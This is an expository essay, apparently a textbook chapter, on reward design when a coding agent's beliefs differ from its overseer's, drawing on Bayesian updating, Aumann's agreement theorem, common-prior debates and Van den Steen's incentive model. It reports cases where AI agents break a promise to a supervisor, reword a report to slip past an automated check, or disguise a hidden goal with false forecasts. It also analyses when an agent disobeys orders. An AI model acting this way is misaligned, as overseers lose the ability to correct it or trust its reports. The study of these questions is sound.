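# Reward design when a learned agent's beliefs diverge from its overseer's

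## Agents, overseers, rewards and beliefs

Reward design means deciding what a learning system receives credit for. AI developers use rewards to shape a system's behavior, and a large literature covers rewards that omit something people care about, so that the system pursues a different goal from its makers. Another problem arises when the system and its overseers want the same result but disagree about which action will produce it. Economists have studied this problem in firms, where a manager and an employee may both want a project to succeed but hold opposite views on how to run it.

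Here, the agent is the learned system that chooses actions. The overseer is the person or body that instructs the agent, rewards it and can correct it. Economists call the overseer the principal, and the agent they study is usually an employee or contractor.

### The rewrite-or-patch case

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs software, is fixing a faulty module. The agent is 80% sure that the module needs a rewrite. Its overseer is 90% sure that a small patch is the right repair, and orders the patch. Both want the software to work. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the two repairs will succeed. A party's belief strength, written ν, is the probability it gives to the option it thinks most likely to be right, so ν is 0.8 for the agent and 0.9 for the overseer. With two options, ν ranges from 0.5 (no idea) to 1 (certainty).

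These figures are priors, the probabilities each party assigns before seeing the next piece of evidence. The agent and the overseer then run a diagnostic, and the log contains an error pattern that occurs 60% of the time when a patch is the right repair and 20% of the time when a rewrite is needed. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence, by multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of these products. For the agent, the product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the rewrite and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the patch, so its confidence in the rewrite falls to 0.16/0.28, about 57%. For the overseer, the product is 0.54 for the patch and 0.02 for the rewrite, so its confidence in the patch rises to about 96%.

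The agent and the overseer have both updated towards the patch by exactly the amount Bayes' rule requires. They still disagree about what to do because they started with different priors, which the rule does not determine. A second, independent log with the same pattern would lower the agent's probability for the rewrite to 31% and end the disagreement, but someone may have to choose a repair before that log exists.

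Expected reward is the sum of the rewards from each possible result, weighted by probability. Suppose that, before the diagnostic, the agent expects an outcome reward, which depends on whether the task actually succeeds: 10 points if the software works and nothing if it fails. Under the agent's probabilities, a rewrite is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points and a patch is worth 2. Under the overseer's, a rewrite is worth 1 point and a patch is worth 9. The repair with the higher expected reward therefore depends on whose beliefs are used. Raising the reward to 100 points widens the agent's gap between the repairs from 6 points to 60, so a larger reward for success can outweigh a fixed penalty for disobedience.

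In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that an agent, having observed x, picks the action a that maximises the sum of P(θ | x) × u(a, θ) over the possible states of the world θ. Here P is the agent's posterior and u is how much it values each result. A Bayesian agent is one that has coherent probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule and chooses in this way. Such an agent can still be wrong about the module, because the rule doesn't require P to match the true probabilities.

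### Reward as a training signal and as a described incentive

The 10 points in the example could reach a learned system by two quite different routes.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out the standard notation. A model with parameters θ, which earlier denoted states of the world, gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). This distribution is called the policy. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], averaged over prompts and the model's own responses. Each step updates the parameters by θ ← θ + ηĝ, where ĝ is an estimate of the direction in which J increases and η is the step size. Developers commonly add a term that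 keeps the policy close to the starting one, as the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes.

The reward r is used to compute the update and need not appear in anything the model reads. If the coding agent tries a rewrite and the grader returns a high score, the agent becomes more likely to rewrite in similar situations, even though it has received nothing it could want. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) used this point to argue that reward reinforces whatever computation led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may come to care about putting away rubbish without thinking about reward. He noted that selecting for high reward selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies it. He limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient training algorithms.

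The other route is a described incentive, which is a target in the agent's instructions or a goal it has already acquired. A system that can plan can take this incentive into account when it chooses. Training can teach a system to act on its beliefs about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot further on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after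 training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the tendency grew with training in this run. The result concerns unreleased snapshots of one model, and the researchers accept that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward.

Merely telling a model about a reward often has little effect on its performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 language models money for correct answers on eight tasks from experimental economics and found no detectable effect on accuracy. Some tasks left no room for improvement, since every model could already add three small numbers. On the hard tasks, an offer of money does not help a model that is unable to count the zeros in a large table. In *Incentive-Responsive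 Agents*, Su (2026) also found no detectable effect of motivational wording on success in 240 runs (p = 0.62). He argues that a real incentive must be something the overseer can set and the agent can observe, must depend on verified results, and must enter the agent's options or payoff. A policy of allocating more computing resources raised success on his hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but this is stronger evidence that the resources helped than that the agents wanted to earn them.

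Incentives change a model's choices more readily than its accuracy. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had six models bargain over 100 tokens by declaring how much they valued them. When the penalty for a false declaration exceeded the possible gain, five of the six almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. The stated incentive had little effect in four other tasks, where the instructions only restated an objective the model already had. A target stated in words can still change behaviour when it suggests a particular action. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose task was to detect risk and which was under pressure to meet a performance target. An automatic check rejected its reports if they contained words such as "penalties". The agent reworded its report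 to pass the check and did not point out that the check conflicted with its task.

Talk of "motivating" an AI system runs the two routes together. A manager who offers a bonus takes the employee's wants and opinions as they are and changes what pays. A developer who changes a training reward changes the agent. After enough updates the coding agent may apply patches when told to, and its record of rewards will not show whether it now thinks patches work or has only acquired a habit of complying. Even the size of a reward means something different. In the plain update rule above, multiplying every reward by ten makes each step ten times larger, as a larger η would; it does not hold out a bigger prize to a system weighing its options. (If the pull towards the starting policy stays fixed, the ratio between the two does matter.)

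Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, contrast employees, who arrive with their own utility functions (rankings of outcomes), with AI systems, whose designers set their goals. This contrast fades once a system's reward departs from what people want, because the two sides then have reason to act strategically towards each other. The methods still differ, however. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that reinforcement learning can modify an AI's utility function in response to its past actions, which most economic models do not allow for. The economics of incentives therefore applies most directly to an agent that already plans towards a goal. Applying it to the training signal requires a separate argument.

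### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is to treat a reward function as a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Lawyers and economists long ago stopped expecting contracts to be complete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify every fact. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons: designers overlook side effects, engineering costs money, some rewards require learning methods that don't exist yet, and developers plan to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

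In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase because law and custom require it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend the point to agents built on language models, noting that developers can optimise a system hard and still not know what it is optimising.

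The coding agent's contract has gaps of this kind. "The software works" might mean that it passes today's tests or that it keeps working after next year's changes. An overseer can also write a belief into the reward by mistake. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy), reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will bring it about. An overseer who rewards the agent for applying the patch is rewarding what they think will make the software work. If the module needed a rewrite instead, the agent gets the reward even though it has failed to fix the software.

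Even if the reward captured everything the overseer values about the software, the dispute would remain, because the agent would still be 80% sure of the rewrite. A standard economic remedy for some conflicts of interest is to "sell the firm to the agent" so that it bears the full consequences of its choices. But a coding agent with a full stake in working software would still rewrite the module. A reward can define success completely without settling whose probabilities should be used to choose the method.

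### What it means for the agent to believe something

So far the 80% has represented the agent's belief, but we have not said what it means for a language model to have a belief. There are at least three possible definitions, and what a model believes can depend on which one we use.

A stated belief is the probability the model gives when asked for it. An implied belief is the probability that would make sense of the model's choices, given what it is trying to achieve. An attributed belief is the one a designer or other observer assigns to the model because doing so predicts its behaviour. Attribution draws on a philosophical position called interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises roughly as the view that a system has beliefs if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Other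 philosophers require more. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats belief as an internal state that represents the world and is defective if false. Predicting what an agent will do does not require settling this disagreement.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives a simple case in which the first two differ. A model says an event has a 60% chance of happening but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. Staking one point to win two has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. A model that cares only about expected points has reason to refuse only if it believes the probability is below one third. The refusal therefore implies a lower probability than the model stated, unless the model dislikes risk.

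Yamin and colleagues tested for such gaps without assuming anything about the models' values. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation, and asked for a diagnosis in a separate one. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had about the disease, adding the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of who was ill based on that probability. The diagnosis improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, so the stated probabilities left out some of that information. The gain was modest for strong models. Adding the diagnosis cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with about 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout.

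Smolin and Wilder ran the fullest test of attributed belief. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some answers were probabilities and others were decisions. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative, and their decisions changed with the wording. They often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

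The agent's stated beliefs also depend on which copy one asks. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which chain of reasoning preceded them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that context changes a language model's beliefs far more easily than a human's or an animal's. Two copies of the coding agent looking at the same module might give probabilities of 80% and 60%.

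An overseer who hears "80%" therefore learns something about what the agent will do, though how much they learn depends on the model. Predicting obedience means predicting choices, so the economic theory requires the implied belief. The agent in the running case is idealised, with stated, implied and attributed beliefs all equal to 80%. The strongest models come fairly close to this on short, well-defined decisions, but language models' probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another, and the Bayesian description does not fit agents with that problem.

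The rewrite-or-patch case raises three questions. Does a larger reward for working software make the agent more or less willing to apply a patch it expects to fail? Is the agent's confidence justified, or is it overconfident, given that an overseer who may know the system better is 90% sure of the opposite? And what should the overseer reward, penalise or check if the agent's 80% confidence comes from a mistaken picture of the software, or if no single number describes what the agent believes?

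## Disagreement about facts, about goals and about evidence

A coding agent may want to rewrite a module that its overseer has ordered it to patch. The remedy depends on whether they disagree because they hold different views of how such software fails, want different things, or have seen different logs.

Under the Bayesian choice rule, a party's decision depends on its prior p, the evidence I it has seen, and the value u it puts on each result. If two parties following this rule choose different repairs, they must differ in at least one of these terms, unless the repairs are tied.

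**Differing priors** means that only p differs. In the case as first described, the agent starts at 4 to 1 for the rewrite and the overseer at 9 to 1 for the patch, with the same evidence and the same wish for working software. Telling each other their percentages changes nothing, because neither party has evidence that the other lacks. New data can end the dispute. The diagnostic pattern is three times as likely when a patch is the right repair as when a rewrite is, so each independent log showing it triples the odds on the patch. After four such logs, the agent is 95% sure of the patch and the overseer 99.9%. This works only if both interpret the logs the same way and neither began with a probability of zero for the truth. Argument also helps if one party has overlooked what the existing data imply, though an ideal Bayesian agent would not have.

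**Differing goals** means that only u differs. Suppose the agent shares the overseer's 90% confidence in the patch, but gets 20 points for replacing old code on top of the 10 for working software. A rewrite is worth 1 + 20 = 21 points to the agent and a patch is worth 9. More logs in favour of the patch will not change the agent's choice, since even if it were certain of the patch, the rewrite would be worth 20 points and the patch 10. Reducing the reward for replacing code to below 8 points would make the agent prefer the patch.

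**Private information** means that only I differs. Suppose both parties start at even odds. The agent has seen a log that is four times as likely if the module needs a rewrite, and the overseer has repair records that are nine times as likely if a patch is right. The agent is again 80% confident in a rewrite, and the overseer 90% confident in a patch. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, pooling them gives odds of 9 to 4 for the patch, or 69%. The agent should now apply the patch, and the overseer should be less sure of it. They can do this without exchanging the documents if each knows that the other started at even odds, because each can then work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's percentage.

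An agent and its overseer can disagree about facts, goals and evidence at the same time. Which disagreement dominates matters because a larger reward for success can make the agent less obedient when their beliefs differ and more obedient when their goals differ.

### Why private information cannot sustain an open disagreement

Private information explains why two parties disagree when they first meet. It cannot explain why they still disagree once their opinions are fully in the open, as Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved. His theorem has four premises:

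1. Both parties have the same prior p over the possible states of the world.
2. Each party has a partition, which divides the states into cells. It learns which cell contains the true state, cannot distinguish the states within that cell, and updates p by Bayes' rule.
3. Both partitions are common knowledge: each party knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann argues that this assumption costs nothing, because a full description of a state includes what each party learns in it.
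4. The parties' posteriors for some event A, written q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge too.

It follows that q₁ = q₂. Let C be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the parties. C consists of whole cells of the first party's partition, and that party's posterior for A is q₁ in each of them, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. Averaging over these cells gives p(A | C) = q₁. The same reasoning for the second party gives p(A | C) = q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal because both parties share the prior p. With separate priors, the same argument shows only that p₁(A | C) = q₁ and p₂(A | C) = q₂, which can differ.

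Two parties can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely states. A claim A is true in states 1 and 4. The first party can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second can tell only whether it is state 4. In state 1, the first party gives A a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. The disagreement can persist because the second party cannot rule out state 3, in which the first party would not know the second's number. They can resolve it by announcing their probabilities in turn. When the second party announces 1/3, both can exclude state 4. If the first party then still announces 1/2, the second can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

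*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews work that relaxes most of these premises. Similar results hold when the parties are only fairly sure of each other's opinions, and for some agents with limited computing power. The paper cites Scott Aaronson's result that two Bayesians who exchange about a thousand bits have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10%. The theory also implies that if two parties have a common prior, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below the estimate it has just announced itself. So if the overseer says "90% for the patch" and can reliably foresee that the agent will answer with a lower number, differences in evidence alone cannot explain the dispute.

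The common prior is the one premise that can't be relaxed in this way. If the coding agent and its overseer are honest, reason in a roughly Bayesian way and have talked the matter through, but one still puts 80% on the rewrite and the other 90% on the patch, then their priors differ.

### Whether rational parties can have different priors

Economists call the first premise the common prior assumption. Aumann attributes its main defence to John Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of games with incomplete information, who argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He noted that this might count against Harsanyi's view, but that such people may also disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors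 in reasoning.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but resist personal probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory derives both separately for each decision maker. If a taste for rewriting code needs no justification, it is not obvious why an initial opinion about rewriting code should need one. The theory also still has content when priors differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which takes up Morris's work, rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

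However, Cowen and Hanson point out that evidence rarely settles a question with certainty, so if every prior is rational, almost every belief is too. A person could even switch priors from one minute to the next without being irrational. Most people who accept that different people can have different priors would reject such switching, so they need a reason to treat the two cases differently. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson later responded to the comparison between priors and tastes. He argued that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant, so the two need not follow the same rules.

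Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks where priors come from. He gives each party a pre-prior, written q, which describes what it would believe before learning which priors nature had handed out. He then requires the party's actual prior to be what it would get by updating the pre-prior on that assignment:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

for any event E, where pᵢ is party i's prior and qᵢ its pre-prior. He calls this condition pre-rationality.

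Suppose the coding agent considers a swap in which it received the overseer's prior and the overseer received the agent's. If it thinks the module would be just as likely to need a rewrite after the swap, the left side of the equation stays the same, so the right side must too. But the right side is 0.8 under the agent's prior and 0.1 under the overseer's, so the agent cannot regard the swap as irrelevant to whether the module needs a rewrite. To keep its 80% estimate, it must believe that it would have received a prior favouring rewrites only in situations where rewrites were more likely to be right. It must also believe that the overseer's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with the agent's own.

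Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the difference to genes, because the rules of inheritance are the same for everyone, and whether the universe is finite does not affect who inherits a gene for believing that it is. Each must claim that the process that produced his own prior was better at finding the truth.

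*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* applies the condition to an AI system designed by a drunk programmer. The system's prior contains an optimism setting that runs from −100, where it expects disaster everywhere, to +100, where it expects heaven. If the programmer's choice had nothing to do with how dangerous the world is, a system that learns this can't keep its optimism and remain pre-rational. Training on data is less arbitrary than the programmer's choice, and Hanson's treatment of culture suggests how to deal with it. He counts what a child extracts from its surroundings as information, and only the remainder as prior. By this standard, a coding agent that favours rewrites because its training included thousands of failed patches has private information, even if it cannot list the cases.

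*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right". A pre-prior is itself a belief, so an agent could ask where it came from too. Justification has to start somewhere, and a critic can ask why it should start one step before the prior. Hanson also allows pre-priors to differ, so two parties could both satisfy his condition and still disagree, each convinced that its own origins were more reliable. His argument does not rule out different priors, but it makes them hard to defend for anyone who accepts that both parties' priors came about in much the same way.

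### Self-favouring priors

According to Cowen and Hanson, people constantly make this kind of claim about themselves. People keep disagreeing after discussion and can predict each other's replies, which the theory rules out for honest truth-seekers with a common prior. They think a simple mechanism explains most of this. Moods, framing and chance associations push people towards different first impressions. Each person also has a self-favouring prior, meaning they would think they reason better than others even without any evidence. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague.

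Cowen and Hanson then argue that such disagreements are usually dishonest in a special sense, since they accept that people mostly believe what they say when they disagree. People criticise others for self-serving beliefs, as when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. These criticisms suggest a standard that forbids self-favouring priors, and people break it when they trust their own judgement over that of equally able opponents. Cowen and Hanson's root explanation is that most people are not fundamentally truth-seekers, and that their beliefs also serve other ends, such as self-confidence and impressing others. Self-deception usually keeps people from noticing this.

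The argument is weakest where it moves from these criticisms to a standard about priors. The administrator's critics complain that he has a stake in the result and too little evidence for his view. They can consistently say this and still believe that two disinterested people may start from different priors. Cowen and Hanson also exempt from the charge of dishonesty anyone who accepts self-favouring priors and stops criticising others for them. The charge is therefore less secure than the proposed mechanism, which requires only that people overrate their own reasoning, whatever the cause.

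An agent with a self-favouring prior would be hard to correct through discussion. If it were told that the overseer is 90% sure of the patch, it would mainly conclude that the overseer reasons badly.

### Whose probabilities should judge the agent

The agent expects 8 points from rewriting the module, but the expected value under the overseer's prior is 1. Suppose that leaving the module alone is worth 5 points, because staff can work around the fault. Compared with leaving it alone, deploying an agent that will rewrite the module has an expected gain of 3 points under the agent's probabilities and an expected loss of 4 under the overseer's.

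To define how badly an AI system can do, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) must choose whose prior to use in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their designer produces the agent and decides whether to deploy it, and so acts as the overseer here. The designer's preferences are represented by a reward function, which is uncertain, as are the workings of the environment and its starting state. Earlier work commonly treats the prior over these as the agent's. Marklund and colleagues treat it as the designer's, because a prior built into the agent is part of what the designer is evaluating. For example, an agent convinced that all its plans succeed would pass any test that judged it by its own beliefs.

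In their account the designer's uncertainty has two sources. Empirical uncertainty is ordinary ignorance of how the world works. Specification uncertainty comes from not having had time to write down something the designer could in principle spell out, and it is the only kind they allow about the designer's own preferences. Performance is the expected return, averaged over everything the designer considers possible. They compare it with two reference points. Baseline value, V₀ here, is what the designer would expect with no agent deployed, like the 5 points above. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is what the designer would expect if events unfolded in a simple way unrelated to human preferences. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

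V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

The worked example is a small grid where human activity has already moved things to a good position. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent is at least 0.5-catastrophic if the designer expects it to score 3.9 or less, whatever score the agent itself forecasts.

No one knows the truth when deciding whether to deploy, so an evaluation at that point has to rely on someone's beliefs, though the truth would seem a better standard than either party's. A single result afterwards mostly reflects luck, and an overseer who gave a rewrite a 10% chance of working can explain its success that way. Many results are more informative. If rewrites succeed in 80 of 100 similar modules, the overseer's 90% confidence in patches was wrong, and so was any evaluation based on it. Marklund and colleagues allow a third party's beliefs to replace the designer's,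 which would suit a case where an independent engineer knows the software better than either side.

Using the designer's prior is sound for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because the designer can act only on their own beliefs. That doesn't mean the agent should adopt this prior when it chooses a repair, since it could then never correct the designer's factual mistakes. To predict what the agent will do, the overseer still has to use the agent's probabilities.

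### Telling a different belief from a different goal

The overseer often sees only that the agent disobeyed, not whether its beliefs or its values led it to do so. Cowen and Hanson note in passing that choices alone cannot settle this, because if some prior and set of values predict an agent's choices, any other prior can predict them equally well with different values.

In the running case, the agent has a prior of 0.8 for the rewrite and gets 10 points for any success, so it values a rewrite at 8 and a patch at 2. A second agent could share the overseer's prior, 0.1 for the rewrite and 0.9 for the patch, but value success at 80 points if the module needed a rewrite and about 2.2 if it needed only a patch. Its expected values would be 0.1 × 80 = 8 and 0.9 × 2.2 ≈ 2, the same as the first agent's. Valuing success this way need not be strange. If patching a module that needs a rewrite would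 destroy customers' records, an agent that cares about those records far more than the overseer does might rewrite as a precaution, while agreeing that a patch would probably work.

Showing both agents more logs will not help tell them apart. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each state by the same likelihood for both agents, so their products of probability and value stay proportional, and both will switch to the patch after the same log.

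Logs do reveal a cruder difference in goals. The agent that gets 20 points for replacing old code will keep rewriting however strongly the evidence favours the patch, while the agent with the differing prior switches to the patch after two logs with the pattern. Before seeing any logs, the agent with the differing prior should give up as much as 0.4 points to see two of them, because there is about a 10% chance that both will show the pattern and change its choice. The agent that wants new code should give up nothing, since no log could change its choice. Ignoring evidence doesn't prove that an agent has a different goal, though, because an agent that was 99% sure of the rewrite would also ignore two logs.

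To detect the agent that worries about customers' records, the overseer has to ask about something other than the repair, such as whether the next log will show the pattern. An agent that is 80% sure the module needs the rewrite should expect the pattern with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%, while one that shares the overseer's beliefs should put it at 56%. If the overseer rewards accurate forecasts, and the agent values that reward equally whichever repair the module needs, the overseer can infer the belief behind the agent's choice from its forecast.

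Bets can also show whether an agent suspects that the overseer knows something it doesn't. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when two parties have different priors and each has private information, each will bet for or against an event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both sides at odds in between. A coding agent that declines both sides of a bet on the patch may be allowing for what the overseer knows. An agent that simply dislikes unknown probabilities would also decline both sides, so this evidence is weaker than the forecast.

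An agent with a hidden goal has a reason to give a false forecast, because "28%" makes its disobedience look like an honest difference of opinion. Checking the forecast against later logs won't expose the deception, since an honest agent with a mistaken prior would be wrong by as much. The overseer can learn more by asking the same question of copies of the agent that have no repair to choose or order to resist. If they answer 56% on average while the copies asking to rewrite answer 28%, the stated belief depends on what the agent stands to gain from it. That points to a difference in goals, provided the overseer asks enough copies to rule out ordinary variation between them.

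## Why stronger rewards for success can weaken obedience

If an overseer establishes that the agent has no hidden goal and simply thinks the patch will fail, the overseer still has to get the patch applied. Giving the agent a larger stake in the result, as economists often advise, can backfire. *Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005; revised in 2007 as *The Cost of Incentives under Disagreement*) shows that when the two sides have differing priors, an agent that cares more about success has more reason to follow its own view of how to achieve it. The paper is about principals and agents in firms. Its reasoning can be applied to the coding agent and its overseer, but whether trained systems behave this way is a separate question.

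### When the agent obeys

A project succeeds if the agent takes the right one of two actions, and fails otherwise. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The overseer orders one action, and the agent thinks the other is right with probability ν, which is more than one half. The disagreement is open, meaning that each side knows what the other believes and neither changes its mind on learning it. Three more quantities describe what the agent stands to gain or lose:

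- α is the share of a success that the agent receives, between 0 and 1.
- γ is the agent's intrinsic motivation, the value it puts on success apart from any pay.
- c is the disobedience penalty, which the agent bears if it takes the action it was told not to take.

A success is therefore worth α + γ to the agent. If it obeys, it expects the project to succeed with probability 1 − ν, so obedience is worth (α + γ)(1 − ν). If it disobeys, it expects success with probability ν but pays the penalty, which gives (α + γ)ν − c. The agent obeys if the first amount is at least as large as the second (assuming it obeys when the two are equal). Rearranging gives the obedience condition:

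c ≥ (α + γ)(2ν − 1)

The factor 2ν − 1 is the difference between the two actions' chances of success, as the agent sees them. Multiplying it by the value of success gives what the agent expects to lose by obeying, and the penalty has to be at least that large.

For the coding agent, ν is 0.8, so 2ν − 1 is 0.6. Suppose it has no intrinsic motivation. With a share of 0.1, a penalty of 0.06 is enough to make it apply the patch. With a share of 1, the penalty has to be 0.6, more than half the value of the whole project.

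Intrinsic motivation (γ) has the same effect as rewarding success. If γ is 0.1, the penalty needed at a share of 0.1 doubles to 0.12, and even an agent that earns nothing from success will disobey unless the penalty is at least 0.06. The required penalty also rises with the agent's confidence. At a full share, it is 0.1 for an agent that is only 55% sure of the rewrite and 1 for an agent that is certain.

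The overseer's confidence does not appear in the condition. The agent will make the same choice whether the overseer is 60% or 99% sure of the patch, because the agent has already taken the overseer's opinion into account and kept its own.

For a fixed penalty, the condition implies that the agent obeys only if its share is at most c/(2ν − 1) − γ. With a penalty of 0.06, the coding agent obeys up to a share of 0.1 and rewrites the module at any larger share.

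### Why pay has the opposite effect when goals differ

Van den Steen contrasts this with the conflict that most incentive theory deals with, in which the agent gets a private benefit from the wrong action. Suppose the agent and the overseer both believe, with probability ρ, that the patch is right, where ρ is more than one half. The agent gets an extra benefit b from rewriting the module, perhaps because it has a taste for new code. Leaving intrinsic motivation aside, obedience is now worth αρ and disobedience is worth α(1 − ρ) + b − c, so the agent obeys if

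c ≥ b − α(2ρ − 1).

The share now has a minus sign in front of it, so the penalty needed falls as the share rises. If ρ is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the penalty needed is 0.24 at a share of 0.1 and zero at a share of 0.5, because the agent values half of a likely success as much as the pleasure of writing new code.

| Agent's share of success | Penalty needed when beliefs differ (ν = 0.8) | Penalty needed when goals differ (ρ = 0.8, b = 0.3) |
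|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both conditions are cases of a more general one. Let s be the probability the agent itself gives to the ordered action being right. The agent then obeys if

c ≥ b + (α + γ)(1 − 2s).

When an agent is rewarded for success, its willingness to follow an order depends on s, the probability it assigns to the order leading to success. An agent with a differing prior has s below one half, so 1 − 2s is positive and a larger reward raises the penalty needed to make it obey. If the agent shares the overseer's belief, s is above one half and a larger reward lowers that penalty. At exactly one half, the size of the reward makes no difference.

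An overseer who misreads the conflict can therefore make it worse. If the overseer raises the reward for working software from 10 points to just over 25, the agent that gets 20 points for replacing old code, and agrees that a patch has a 90% chance of working, will prefer the patch without any threat of a penalty. But for the agent that is 80% sure the rewrite will work, the same increase raises the penalty needed to prevent the rewrite from 6 points to 15.

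Private information alone does not cause this problem. In the earlier case where the two sides' combined evidence puts the patch at 69%, an agent that has worked this out has s = 0.69 and prefers the patch at any positive share. If the combined evidence had favored the rewrite, the overseer would have withdrawn the order. Either way, a bigger stake gives both more reason to share what they know.

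An agent that finds a decisive log while its overseer is asleep may have to act before the two can talk, and a larger share of the reward for success makes it more willing to depart from the previous day's order. An overseer with the same priors would want it to do so after seeing the log, but one with different priors could see everything the agent saw and still object.

### Authority or strong incentives

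An overseer who needs only obedience can set the agent's share at zero. But overseers usually also need the agent to work hard, and the standard reason for paying by results is to encourage effort. Van den Steen concludes that agents subject to authority will have low-powered incentive pay, meaning pay that varies little with success. In the full model, the agent either has weak incentives and follows orders, or has strong incentives and decides for itself.

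An example shows why the overseer switches abruptly from one regime to the other. The coding agent still has ν = 0.8 and no intrinsic motivation, the overseer is still 90% confident in the patch, and the penalty is still 0.06, so the agent obeys only if its share is at most 0.1. The agent can now also put effort into testing and documentation, which are useful whichever repair it makes. Effort e reduces the agent's payoff by e²/2 and adds e√m to the project's value, where m measures how much effort matters. The agent also receives a share α of this added value, so it chooses e = α√m, which raises the project's value by mα.

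Suppose the agent's only reward is its share, α. If the overseer orders the patch and the agent obeys, the overseer expects to keep (1 − α)(0.9 + mα). If the overseer leaves the repair to the agent, it expects the rewrite to fail nine times in ten and expects to keep (1 − α)(0.1 + mα).

When m is below 0.9, effort is worth so little that the best share is zero. Between 0.9 and about 1.1, the best share rises gradually to 0.1. It stays there until m reaches about 4.75, because the overseer would lose its authority if it raised the share any further. At that point, the overseer does equally well by keeping the share at 0.1 or by giving up its authority and raising the share to about 0.49. When m is higher, it prefers the larger share.

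Intermediate shares are poor choices. At m = 4.75, a share of 0.2 leaves the overseer with an expected 0.84, compared with 1.24 at either of the two best shares. That share is high enough to make the agent disobey but too low to get much work out of it. A small change in how much effort matters can therefore cause a large change in pay and end the overseer's control over the choice of repair.

#### When more motivation leaves both sides worse off

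The overseer can lower an agent's pay but not its intrinsic motivation. Van den Steen finds that agents with more intrinsic motivation are more likely to disobey and less likely to work under authority, so firms that employ them have to coordinate their work in other ways. He also finds that more intrinsic motivation can reduce everyone's expected utility, in which case a firm may do best to look for less intrinsically motivated employees.

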